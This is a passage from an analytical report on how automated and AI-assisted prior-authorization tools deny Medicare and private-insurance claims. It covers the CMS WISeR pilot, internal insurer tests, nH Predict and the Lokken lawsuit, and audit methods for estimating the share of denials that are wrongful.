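Injections in the pilot states fell only 7%, and the rest of the effect is growth that occurred only in other states. The estimate for injections therefore relies heavily on the assumption that they would have grown just as fast in the pilot states without the pilot. The untargeted services in the last row also lagged in the pilot states, although chance could explain that gap. If the gap were real and reflected generally slower growth there, the relative fall in both groups of targeted services would shrink to about 13%, which would still be a large effect for a pilot's first six months.

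Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary, but how the effect faded offers a clue. The reduction in injections shrank by more than half between the first quarter and the second, while the reduction in other services shrank only from 21% to 18%.

If reviewers had been correctly stopping improper injections in the first quarter, those requests should have kept failing in the second. The rebound has a few possible explanations. Doctors may have learned how to document proper requests that vendors had been refusing or delaying, in which case patients were entitled to much of the care they lost in the first quarter. Or doctors may have learned how to describe improper requests so that they pass. Some patients may also have received in May the injection they had requested in February, which would make the second quarter look better than it was. Rereading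 a sample of files from both quarters could help tell these explanations apart, since the files should look different under each.

Ohio could provide another test, because about a month before the launch Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. If it did so, any early drop in Ohio came from paperwork, delay and doctors' reluctance to ask, not from refusals. A separate estimate for Ohio would show roughly how much of the six-state decline could occur without refusals, but the published summaries give only the combined figure.

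### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages of them in September (EFF, 2026). Its summary describes widespread delays and denials. EFF opposes the pilot's design and chose what to highlight, but the records themselves are contracts, status reports and correspondence.

Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. A *Washington Post* analysis found that the Texas vendor initially approved 62% of requests and eventually approved 84% after human review, compared with a national rate of 92% in Medicare Advantage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cited those figures in its complaint, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine.

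A high refusal rate alone does not establish wrongful denials. CMS picked these services because it suspected waste, so even a vendor that reviewed every request correctly would refuse a larger share than a Medicare Advantage plan refuses across all its services. The difference between vendors is more informative. Virtix refused over half of its requests in Washington, while the Texas vendor refused about a sixth, although both apply the same national coverage rules (local rules can vary). Either Washington's doctors send in far more improper requests or the two companies read the rules differently. Comparing refusal rates can't separate these explanations because each state has a single vendor, but having both companies review the same files could.

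The released letters show that CMS noticed problems early. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the warnings CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March, and the vendors' replies.

| Vendor | CMS's concern | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
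| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients; possibly inadequate handling of complaints | Blamed technical problems and a compressed start; said the clinical review was unaffected and that it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete decision letters; denial patterns that raised questions about compliance | No written reply in the release |
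| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |

CMS told Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed the deadlines for its corrective plan. The agency later demanded a plan from Virtix for failing to decide requests within 72 hours, as Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports. CMS was willing to use its powers, but most of its complaints concerned lateness and missing letters, which anyone can count from a log without judging any medical decisions. The exception is the question about Virtix's denial patterns.

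Missing letters matter for wrongful denials, however, because the letter gives the doctor the reason for a refusal and instructions for resubmitting, requesting a call, or billing and appealing. A doctor who receives a blank letter or none is less likely to contest the refusal within 120 days. In the earlier arithmetic, poor letters reduce the share of wrongful denials that people challenge and raise the vendor's pay. Nothing in the published letters suggests that any vendor did this on purpose.

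Patients and doctors described long waits. In the status reports, EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Doctors in Ohio told CMS that patients were crying in pain while they waited. Delay is not a wrongful denial as defined here, but a patient in pain may experience it the same way. Delay earns the vendor nothing, because CMS pays only for decisions, but Medicare still saves money if the patient gives up.

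Some doctors reported errors in the decisions themselves. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the vendor still refused the spinal procedure, citing numbness. An Arizona doctor received a refusal about the middle of the back when the patient needed an injection in the neck. Doctors suspected that the software was inventing details. Jeremy Friese, the chief executive of Humata, the Oklahoma vendor, said he had not heard of any such errors and that the system immediately approves 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval.

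Friese's figure does not show what happens to the other 12%. If clinicians approve them a day later, those patients have only a short wait, but if clinicians refuse some, those are wrongful denials. Anyone with the file could check Webb's complaint by looking for a mention of numbness. Hanson is right that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care or show what happened to individuals. Complaints come from dissatisfied people, and nobody has published a second review of the cases behind them.

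### The political fight over the pilot

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued an opinion on the document that launched WISeR. According to Hanson, GAO found that the document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims to private companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The opinion concerns procedure, so it gives opponents a legal argument but no information on whether the vendors decide cases correctly.

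Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS in June asking for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The same month the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

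Congress then passed a stopgap funding law that left WISeR running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and the next spending bill could stop the pilot. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the program. If Congress ends it in its first or second year, most of the evaluators' data will come from a period of broken portals and missing letters, and they may never learn how the vendors perform once their systems work.

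CMS said in its request for applications that it might add vendors, regions or services. An internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the ideas for later years. Sutton told KFF Health News that CMS was not considering any changes to the list of services, though it continues to assess whether any are warranted.

### What the planned evaluation could detect

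CMS requires vendors to cooperate with an independent evaluation that will estimate the pilot's effect on total cost of care and on quality. The results will inform the decision on expansion, under the same legal test that the ambulance pilot had to pass. CMS put whole states into the pilot instead of choosing participants at random, so evaluators will probably compare them with other states, as Neprash and Barnett did. Levin-Scherz notes that the pilot states had chronically high rates of these procedures. If so, good comparison states will be hard to find, as they were in the ambulance pilot.

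Such an evaluation should detect a fall in the use of the services and give a reasonable estimate of how total Medicare spending changed. It could also detect a large rise in deaths or hospital admissions. Such serious harm is unlikely to be the main risk, though, because CMS tried to choose services that patients can safely wait for. Someone wrongly refused an injection will more often stay in pain, sleep badly or stop gardening, and Medicare receives no bill for these harms.

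CMS's idea of watching for substitute treatments comes closer to measuring the likely harm, but the signal would be small, as it was in the ambulance evaluation. Suppose 4% of Medicare patients with chronic back pain would normally get an injection in a given quarter. A 15% fall in injections would leave 0.6% of the patients without one, and if a quarter of those were entitled to it, 0.15% of all the patients would have lost an injection they were entitled to. If a tenth of all the patients start a new pain medication each quarter, and evaluators have a million person-quarters in the pilot states and as many elsewhere, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.12 percentage points in the share starting one.

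They would therefore probably notice if every wrongly affected patient started a new drug, but probably miss it if a third did. The effect would be harder to detect in real data, because this calculation assumes that the pilot states and the others differ only by chance.

Averaging across the six states could also hide a gatekeeper that refuses far too often, because WISeR is in effect six gatekeepers with different software and clinicians. Evaluators can estimate each state separately, but then they have less data for each and no way to tell the vendor's effect from anything else that happened in that state. The vendors are also still changing their software, so a result from 2026 may describe a system that no longer exists by the time anyone decides whether to expand the pilot.

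Evaluators can use the data CMS collects on refusals, resubmissions and reversals to see how often vendors change their own decisions. A vendor that reverses half its refusals on resubmission plainly has a problem with its first decisions, its document requests or both. But when a doctor gives up after a refusal, there is no reversal to count, so a falling reversal rate could mean either that the vendor has improved or that doctors have stopped trying.

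Evaluators can see how some patients fared after treatment that a vendor refused, because doctors in the pilot can treat first and have the bill refused later, or go ahead despite a refusal. A stricter system would not produce this evidence. It partly avoids the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for treatments the gatekeeper approved. The results would not apply directly to everyone who was refused, since these patients' doctors were willing to risk going unpaid. But if these patients did about as well as those whose treatment the vendors had approved, evaluators would have reason to look harder at the refusals.

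## Tests that health insurers ran on their own denial tools

WISeR will have an independent evaluation, but a private insurer can test a similar tool of its own in-house and never publish the results. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, made some of these tests public. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which sells its plans through its subsidiary Aetna.

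The staff quoted a small part of those pages and chose passages that supported their argument that insurers use prior authorization to raise profits. The quoted minutes and emails are good evidence of what managers discussed, but they don't reliably show what managers ignored, because an insurer may have counted its wrongful denials in a document that the staff left out or never received.

The report focuses on post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay. They may go to a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation hospital or, if they are still critically ill, a long-term acute care hospital. In 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average skilled nursing stay and about $1,900 for 30 days of home health visits, so an insurer can save a lot by sending a patient home.

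### CVS's model for automatic approvals

In 2019 CVS was developing a model to predict whether its reviewers would approve a request for an inpatient stay. Analysts trained it on requests from 2017 and the first nine months of 2018, then tested it on those from the next seven months. The software was meant to approve the requests with the highest predicted chance of approval and pass the rest to a person, so it could not wrongly deny anyone by itself.

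The analysts compared two settings. The "Maximize savings" setting approved a request only when the staff time saved was worth more than the expected cost of approving care that a reviewer would have refused. It gained a net $3.6 million or so on Medicare Advantage requests. The other setting approved more requests and lost more than $400,000. The analysts attributed the difference to the "Mistake" rate, which was 1.5% at the first setting and 2.1% at the second.

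The analysts counted a mistake whenever the model approved a request that CVS staff thought the company should have denied, even if the staff were wrong. Some of the staff's denials probably were wrong, since federal inspectors later found that 13% of the denied requests in a sample from Medicare Advantage plans met Medicare's rules. Wrongful denials are also likely to be more common among the counted mistakes than among denials in general, because a model trained on thousands of similar requests will tend to disagree with a reviewer who made an unusual decision.

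The mistake rate was 0.5% for acute hospital admissions and 5.2% for post-acute ones. A presentation the next month suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall but only 2.0% of post-acute admissions.

CVS's figures from October 2022 help explain this caution. The company estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each. At those rates, one denial saves as much as about 145 automated approvals, so automation saves money only if reviewers would have denied fewer than about 1 in 145 of the requests it approves. This calculation does not count the benefit to eligible patients of being spared a wrongful denial.

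CVS told the subcommittee that in setting the model it had focused on the "Maximize savings" approach while still trying to approve more cases automatically. It put the model into use in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only. Earlier, in March 2022, CVS had set aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward."

### CVS's post-acute project and its growing forecast

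CVS's Post-Acute Analytics project, named after the vendor, used AI to monitor patients in skilled nursing facilities in real time. CVS listed the project's main "Value Driver" as "Medical Cost Savings," meaning lower spending on care, though such monitoring could also help patients, for example by catching a worsening condition.

In April 2021 managers gave a CVS vice president about a week to find $19.5 million in savings for the Medicare business in 2022. A project called Post-Acute Analytics offered the largest savings of the ideas that followed. CVS started it in Ohio and Kentucky, and by July planned to extend it to the rest of its Medicare Advantage business. CVS had approved the project in 16 states by the end of 2022.

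CVS first forecast savings of $10 million to $15 million over three years. By November 2021 the forecast had risen to $77.3 million, but it covered an expanded version of the project, so the increase doesn't show that the tool performed better than expected in the first two states. CVS ended the project in 2023. The subcommittee doesn't say why, or how much the project actually saved.

CVS could have made its two-state start a useful pilot by comparing patients in Ohio and Kentucky with similar patients elsewhere on returns to hospital, deaths and the ability to walk or dress after discharge. Within three months, the company was already planning the expansion, though that was barely enough time to collect 30-day readmissions. If the project succeeded, CVS intended to set up a medical review team and judge it partly by how far it reduced stays in skilled nursing and rehabilitation facilities,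 so a wrongful denial that shortened a stay would count in the team's favor.

### UnitedHealthcare's test of automated authorization

In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those the software could approve and those it set aside for staff. The sorting took into account UnitedHealthcare's existing denial rate for the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and the money the company could save by skipping human review.

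In April an internal committee learned that the test had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate," meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the company had validated the increase by finding evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The next month the committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether staff should handle some of the automated decisions. Members worried about the cost of more manual reviews.

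When the committee let the model go forward, the test results it had were the model's speed and a higher denial rate. It accepted the extra denials because someone had checked them, which is the closest any of the quoted tool tests came to examining whether a denial was right. But the minutes describe a search for wrongful approvals only. Suppose reviewers originally denied 80 of 1,000 requests, 15 of them wrongly, and a second review of the approvals finds 20 that break the rules. Denials rise to 100, and the 20 new ones are correct, but the 15 wrongful denials remain. To find them, someone would have had to reread the denied files for overlooked evidence in the patient's favor.

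At its April meeting the committee also approved a tool that points reviewers to relevant passages in a patient's records. In testing, it had cut six to ten minutes from each review. Members asked about bias and were told that the doctor or nurse would verify the evidence. A reviewer can easily verify a highlighted passage but may miss one that the software failed to highlight, and there is no mention of a test for such omissions in the quoted meeting minutes.

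UnitedHealthcare and CVS also looked into predicting appeals. UnitedHealthcare staff met in December 2022 to discuss using machine learning for post-acute care, where the company had seen "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates," according to an email the next month. They wanted to make the correct decision early, partly by collecting better records at the start, which would help any patient. They also wanted to flag the cases most likely to be appealed. CVS planned a model to predict the volume of appeals in 2020 but never used it.

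Approving requests from people who are likely to appeal can make a gatekeeper look better without making it much more accurate. In the earlier example, system B made 600 wrongful denials, and 60 people appealed and 48 won. If the payer could identify those 60 people in advance and approve their requests, it would have no appeals or reversals, and its savings would fall only from $1.452 million to $1.44 million. It would still make 540 wrongful denials, none of which would appear in the appeal records.

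### The rise in post-acute denials

UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all services barely moved, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the company's total figures, the only ones it had to report, concealed the change. These are initial denials, before any appeal. The rates for each type of facility were:

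| Insurer | Facility | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare | Rehabilitation hospital | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare | Long-term acute care | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| CVS | Skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.7% |
| CVS | Rehabilitation hospital | 39.3% | 48.1% |
| CVS | Long-term acute care | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Humana | Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 6.3% |
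| Humana | Rehabilitation hospital | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| Humana | Long-term acute care | 57.3% | 61.4% |

If UnitedHealthcare had kept its 2019 denial rates for each type of facility, it would have made about 46,000 fewer denials in 2022. The subcommittee argues that patients' needs did not change enough to explain the rise, and that the coverage criteria changed little apart from pandemic waivers that loosened them. But looser rules and crowded hospitals may have led doctors to submit more requests that fell outside the criteria, so some of the additional denials could be correct.

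UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing grew ninefold but still ended below CVS's, which stayed near 19%. Both companies have to cover what traditional Medicare covers, but as with the WISeR vendors, the rates alone can't show which company was making mistakes.

Humana's figures show that denials can rise without a new tool. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, and the subcommittee found no evidence that predictive software was responsible. The subcommittee instead points to two training sessions in late 2021, each attended by more than 120 reviewers, where presenters stressed the cost of these hospitals. Some of the rise was a return to pre-pandemic levels.

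Humana had also run exercises in which several reviewers decided the same case. In June 2020, four of seven voted to deny a long-term acute care stay and three to approve it. When trained reviewers split that evenly, the outcome depends largely on which reviewer gets the case, and a single second opinion can't settle whether a denial was wrongful.

### Cigna's PxDx list

Cigna's PxDx system used a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for them, with no predictive model. Software flagged any claim that did not match the list. The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that company doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

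In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test for nerve damage without review, and it considered adding the test to the list. Officials estimated that the change would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. In their presentation, they acknowledged a "negative customer experience" and possible out-of-pocket costs for patients. Cigna added the test. The published account includes no estimate of how many of those patients had a good medical reason for the test.

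In another document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, even if all 17,800 denials were wrong and every appeal succeeded, Cigna would reverse 890 of them and lose about $120,000 of the $2.4 million, so wrongful denials would barely change the savings estimate.

Cigna could have afforded to check for wrongful denials. Former executives said that a normal denial costs a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and a doctor review it. At $300 per claim, having clinicians review a random sample of 300 of the claims Cigna was about to stop paying would have cost $90,000. That would have been enough to estimate the share of wrongful denials to within about 6 percentage points.

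The reviewers would have needed some independence, as Nick van Terheyden's case shows. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed the Maryland doctor's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

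Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said it built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that no patient loses care, since the review happens after treatment. This differs from prior authorization, though a patient who gets an unexpected bill may decline the next test. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said it stopped unneeded care and had saved billions of dollars. The reporters obtained the internal documents through sources, and Cigna declined to answer detailed questions, so any accuracy checks it made are not public.

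### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent, since 2020. The tool compares a patient with past patients and forecasts how long a stay in a skilled nursing facility will last, how much the patient will recover and what help the patient will need at home. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, it draws on records of about six million patients.

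Medicare's coverage of a skilled nursing stay depends on whether the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only such a facility can provide, not on an expected number of days. A forecast based on past stays estimates when similar patients left, but some may have left because an insurer stopped paying or because Medicare's copayment starts after day 20. If staff then steer new patients toward leaving on the forecast date, the forecast will look accurate whether or not those patients were ready to leave.

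In one case the subcommittee describes, nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. One case can't establish a pattern, but Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, writes that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 16.6-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to averages, staff could keep one patient longer than forecast only by discharging others sooner.

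UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, use the forecast to plan discharges and to help choose when to review a stay. They can approve more days, but only doctors can issue a denial. The company says the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

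Even on this account, the tool can affect who loses coverage, because it influences when someone reviews a patient's case. Two equally sick patients with forecasts of 14 and 25 days may have their first serious review 11 days apart. Whether this leads to wrongful denials depends on how carefully the doctors decide.

### The Lokken lawsuit and its 90% figure

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota since November 2023.

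The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth knew the algorithm had "a 90% error rate," according to the complaint quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them, and 180 of the appeals succeed. If every appeal was decided correctly, the insurer made between 180 and 99,980 wrongful denials, so its error rate is between 0.18% and 99.98%. The 90% success rate on appeal would estimate the error rate to within about 4 percentage points if the 200 cases had been picked at random, but patients who appeal are not a random sample.

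A reversal can also follow from a change in the patient's condition, and the figure measures the insurer's final decisions, not the tool's forecasts. Finding nH Predict's error rate would require comparing its forecasts with the days of care that patients turned out to need. Still, a 90% reversal rate is a strong reason to examine the denials that nobody appealed.

The plaintiffs can also cite the Senate denial rates, but those rates cover requests for admission, while the lawsuit centers on stays that UnitedHealthcare cut short. About a third of the 46,000 additional denials were for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. There is also a dispute over when naviHealth began managing skilled nursing requests for UnitedHealthcare. According to the subcommittee, 2022 was the first full year, but UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth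 began some of this work in July 2019. A before-and-after comparison could give different results depending on which date is right.

### Where the litigation stands

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The court therefore does not have to decide whether any patient was entitled to more days, and the plaintiffs could win without anyone establishing how many denials were wrong.

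The case may still bring useful evidence to light. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on:

- the goals and design of nH Predict
- the savings it projected from buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims
- how it evaluated and disciplined care coordinators
- how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool

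Elkins did not require the insurer to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs' experts cannot use this order to rerun the forecasts. The documents go to the plaintiffs, and the public will mainly see those that either side files to support its case.

UnitedHealth denies liability. Elkins let the company amend its answer on September 1, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) identifies the new argument as a filed-rate defense, which generally bars courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. Elkins's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class status and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Elkins asked both sides in September to propose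 new dates, so these may have changed.

Humana faces a similar class action over nH Predict. In the California lawsuit over PxDx, the U.S. District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to seek class status and Cigna until December 23 to respond.

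## Programs that re-decide a random sample of denials

The appeals in the Lokken case can't show UnitedHealthcare's error rate, but anyone with access to the files could estimate it by re-deciding a random sample of denials. Federal auditors have done this for private Medicare plans, and states do it every year for unemployment insurance and food assistance. These programs check the work of ordinary staff and claims software and weren't designed to test AI, but the method would be the same for a predictive model.

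### The Inspector General's audit of Medicare Advantage

The clearest example in health care is *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). It covered 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which had almost 80% of enrollees. Each insurer listed every denial it issued from June 1 to June 7, 2019. From the combined list, the auditors drew 250 denials of prior authorization requests and 250 denials of payment for care patients had already received.

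The auditors sampled proportionally fewer cases from the biggest insurers to avoid sending them too many file requests. The two insurers with the most prior authorization denials issued 42% of the total but supplied only 50 of the 250 cases. To correct for this, they weighted each case by the number of denials it represented.

Coding experts then compared each file with the rule the insurer had cited. That settled most cases, such as claims filed after the deadline. In 162 cases the answer depended on whether the patient needed the service, so a physician read the medical records. If that physician thought the service was necessary, a panel of three physicians discussed the case, and the service counted as necessary only if they agreed.

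| | Prior authorization | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Denials listed by the insurers | 12,452 | 270,378 |
| Cases drawn | 250 | 250 |
| Cases left after exclusions | 247 | 183 |
| Share that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Share that met the rules and that insurers reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

The auditors excluded 67 of the 250 payment cases, mostly because they were not real refusals. Some were duplicates of other claims, and others were bills that doctors had filed only for the record. The auditors estimated that such entries made up about 41% of the payment denials on the insurers' lists. A payer that counts denials directly from its claims system may therefore count many that are not refusals.

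For prior authorization, 13.3% amounts to about 1,630 wrongly refused requests in one week, or about 85,000 over 2019 if the other weeks were similar. Insurers reversed about 340 of the week's 1,630 within three months, mostly after an appeal. That is roughly a fifth, compared with 8% in the earlier example of systems A and B. If a fifth were corrected there too, the two systems' savings would differ by about 6% instead of 2.4%, which is still small compared with the fourfold difference in wrongful denials.

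Because the auditors read the files, they could also see what had gone wrong, which an appeal rate doesn't show. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that isn't in Medicare's rules. Another refused a Botox treatment for incontinence, citing a lack of records that were already in the file. After receiving the auditors' request, a third found that its software had misrouted a physical therapy claim and that the same fault may have affected 163 others.

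### Objections to the 13% figure

America's Health Insurance Plans, the industry's trade group, called the sample "extraordinarily small," according to a commentary co-written by Pandya. It pointed out that the auditors had questioned only 33 of 247 prior authorization denials. But the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the total number of denials. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 8.9%, would mean about 1,090 wrongful denials in a week.

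The more serious limits are that the sample covers a single week and can't be used to rank insurers. The nine insurers with the fewest denials supplied 120 prior authorization cases, an average of 13 each. An insurer with two wrongful denials out of 13 could have a true rate of 3% or 40%.

The applicable rules are also disputed. Several denials followed the insurer's own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. CMS told the auditors that insurers could add evidence-based criteria that didn't contradict Medicare's coverage rules, but it had not said what counted as a contradiction. The auditors could therefore say that traditional Medicare would probably have paid, but not that every denial broke the rules for Medicare Advantage.

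A federal rule has since narrowed this gap. According to KFF, it requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, starting with plan year 2024, and governs how they may fill in incomplete criteria. The 13% figure is from 2019, when guidance was looser and some insurers' post-acute denial rates had not yet risen, so it is not an estimate of today's error rate.

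### Why appeal figures are so much higher

KFF's 81% overturn rate for 2024 covers only the 11.5% of denials that somebody appealed. Reversals on appeal therefore come to about 9% of all denials, which is consistent with a finding that 13% of denials were wrong.

Appeals and audits measure different things, so their figures differ even as shares of all denials. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. Auditors that year estimated that 2.8% of denials both met the rules and were reversed within three months, with an upper limit of 5.7%. Some reversals came later, and the audit's June week may not represent the year. But the gap suggests that some successful appeals supplied information missing from requests that the insurer had fairly denied on the file it had.

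Insurers may also overturn denials for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public score for quality. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to concede them. A high overturn rate would then partly reflect concern about the rating.

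In traditional Medicare, appeals succeed much less often. KFF reports that reviewers there refused 22.9% of requests in fiscal 2024, about three times the Medicare Advantage rate. It also reports that only 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022, the last year with comparable data. One likely reason for the low success rate is that doctors can resubmit a refused request with better documents, so many winnable cases never become appeals.

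MedCity News (2026) reports KFF's finding that in 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, and 43% in the federally run marketplace for individual insurance. The Medicare Advantage rate was 81% in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare. KFF took the 2024 numbers from reports to CMS and the 2025 numbers from 14 insurers' own websites, where reporting standards are unclear. The drop may therefore come from the change in data sources rather than a change in how insurers behave.

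### The later federal reports

In June 2026 the Inspector General published two more reports, on patients leaving the hospital for further care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, and HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the two costlier kinds of hospital. For both, the auditors collected denial and appeal counts from 19 insurers for June 2024 and did not reopen files, as they had before. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others.

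| | Skilled nursing | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term acute care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Share of all denials overturned on appeal | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Overturned denials per 100 requests | 2.1 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

Skilled nursing denials have by far the highest overturn rate on appeal. But a patient who requests long-term acute care is four times as likely as one who requests skilled nursing to receive a denial that the insurer later overturns, because insurers deny a much larger share of those requests. Neither comparison covers denials that nobody appealed, which make up 82% of skilled nursing denials.

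NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of the skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that decided requests themselves denied 11%, and 97% of appeals against its denials succeeded. Its denials are therefore an obvious choice for random sampling. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that the Inspector General plans an in-depth review of sampled case files on post-acute care. LeadingAge represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, which gain when insurers approve more stays.

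CMS, which regulates these plans, reviews sampled denials in its audits, but as of 2022 it did not calculate the rate of inappropriate denials. Its *2024 Audit and Enforcement Report* counts 39 audits of 36 insurers' parent organizations that year. In 2025 a dispute over a government contract reduced the number of audits. The *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* lists coverage decisions made without all the available patient information among the failures auditors found that year. In it, CMS warns insurers against denying care on the basis of abbreviated summaries of medical records, which applies directly to software that writes such summaries for reviewers.

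By contrast, traditional Medicare does have an annual rate for improper payments. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts it at 6.55% for fiscal 2025.

CMS does publish accuracy rates for some of the contractors that review requests in traditional Medicare. LeadingAge reports that in a review program for home health care, the contractor's accuracy was 97.7% in fiscal 2024, while 51.6% of first-level appeals succeeded. Both numbers can be right. The contractor approved 84.4% of requests, so if the accuracy rate covers approvals and refusals together, and all of the errors were refusals, about 15% of refusals were wrong. An accuracy rate for refusals alone would remove the ambiguity, for this contractor and for WISeR's vendors.

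### Unemployment insurance, where states reinvestigate

The most thorough routine check on denials is Denied Claims Accuracy, which has covered unemployment insurance in the United States since August 2001. States run the benefit under federal oversight, and federal regulations require them to audit their own decisions, including denials. The Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains the method.

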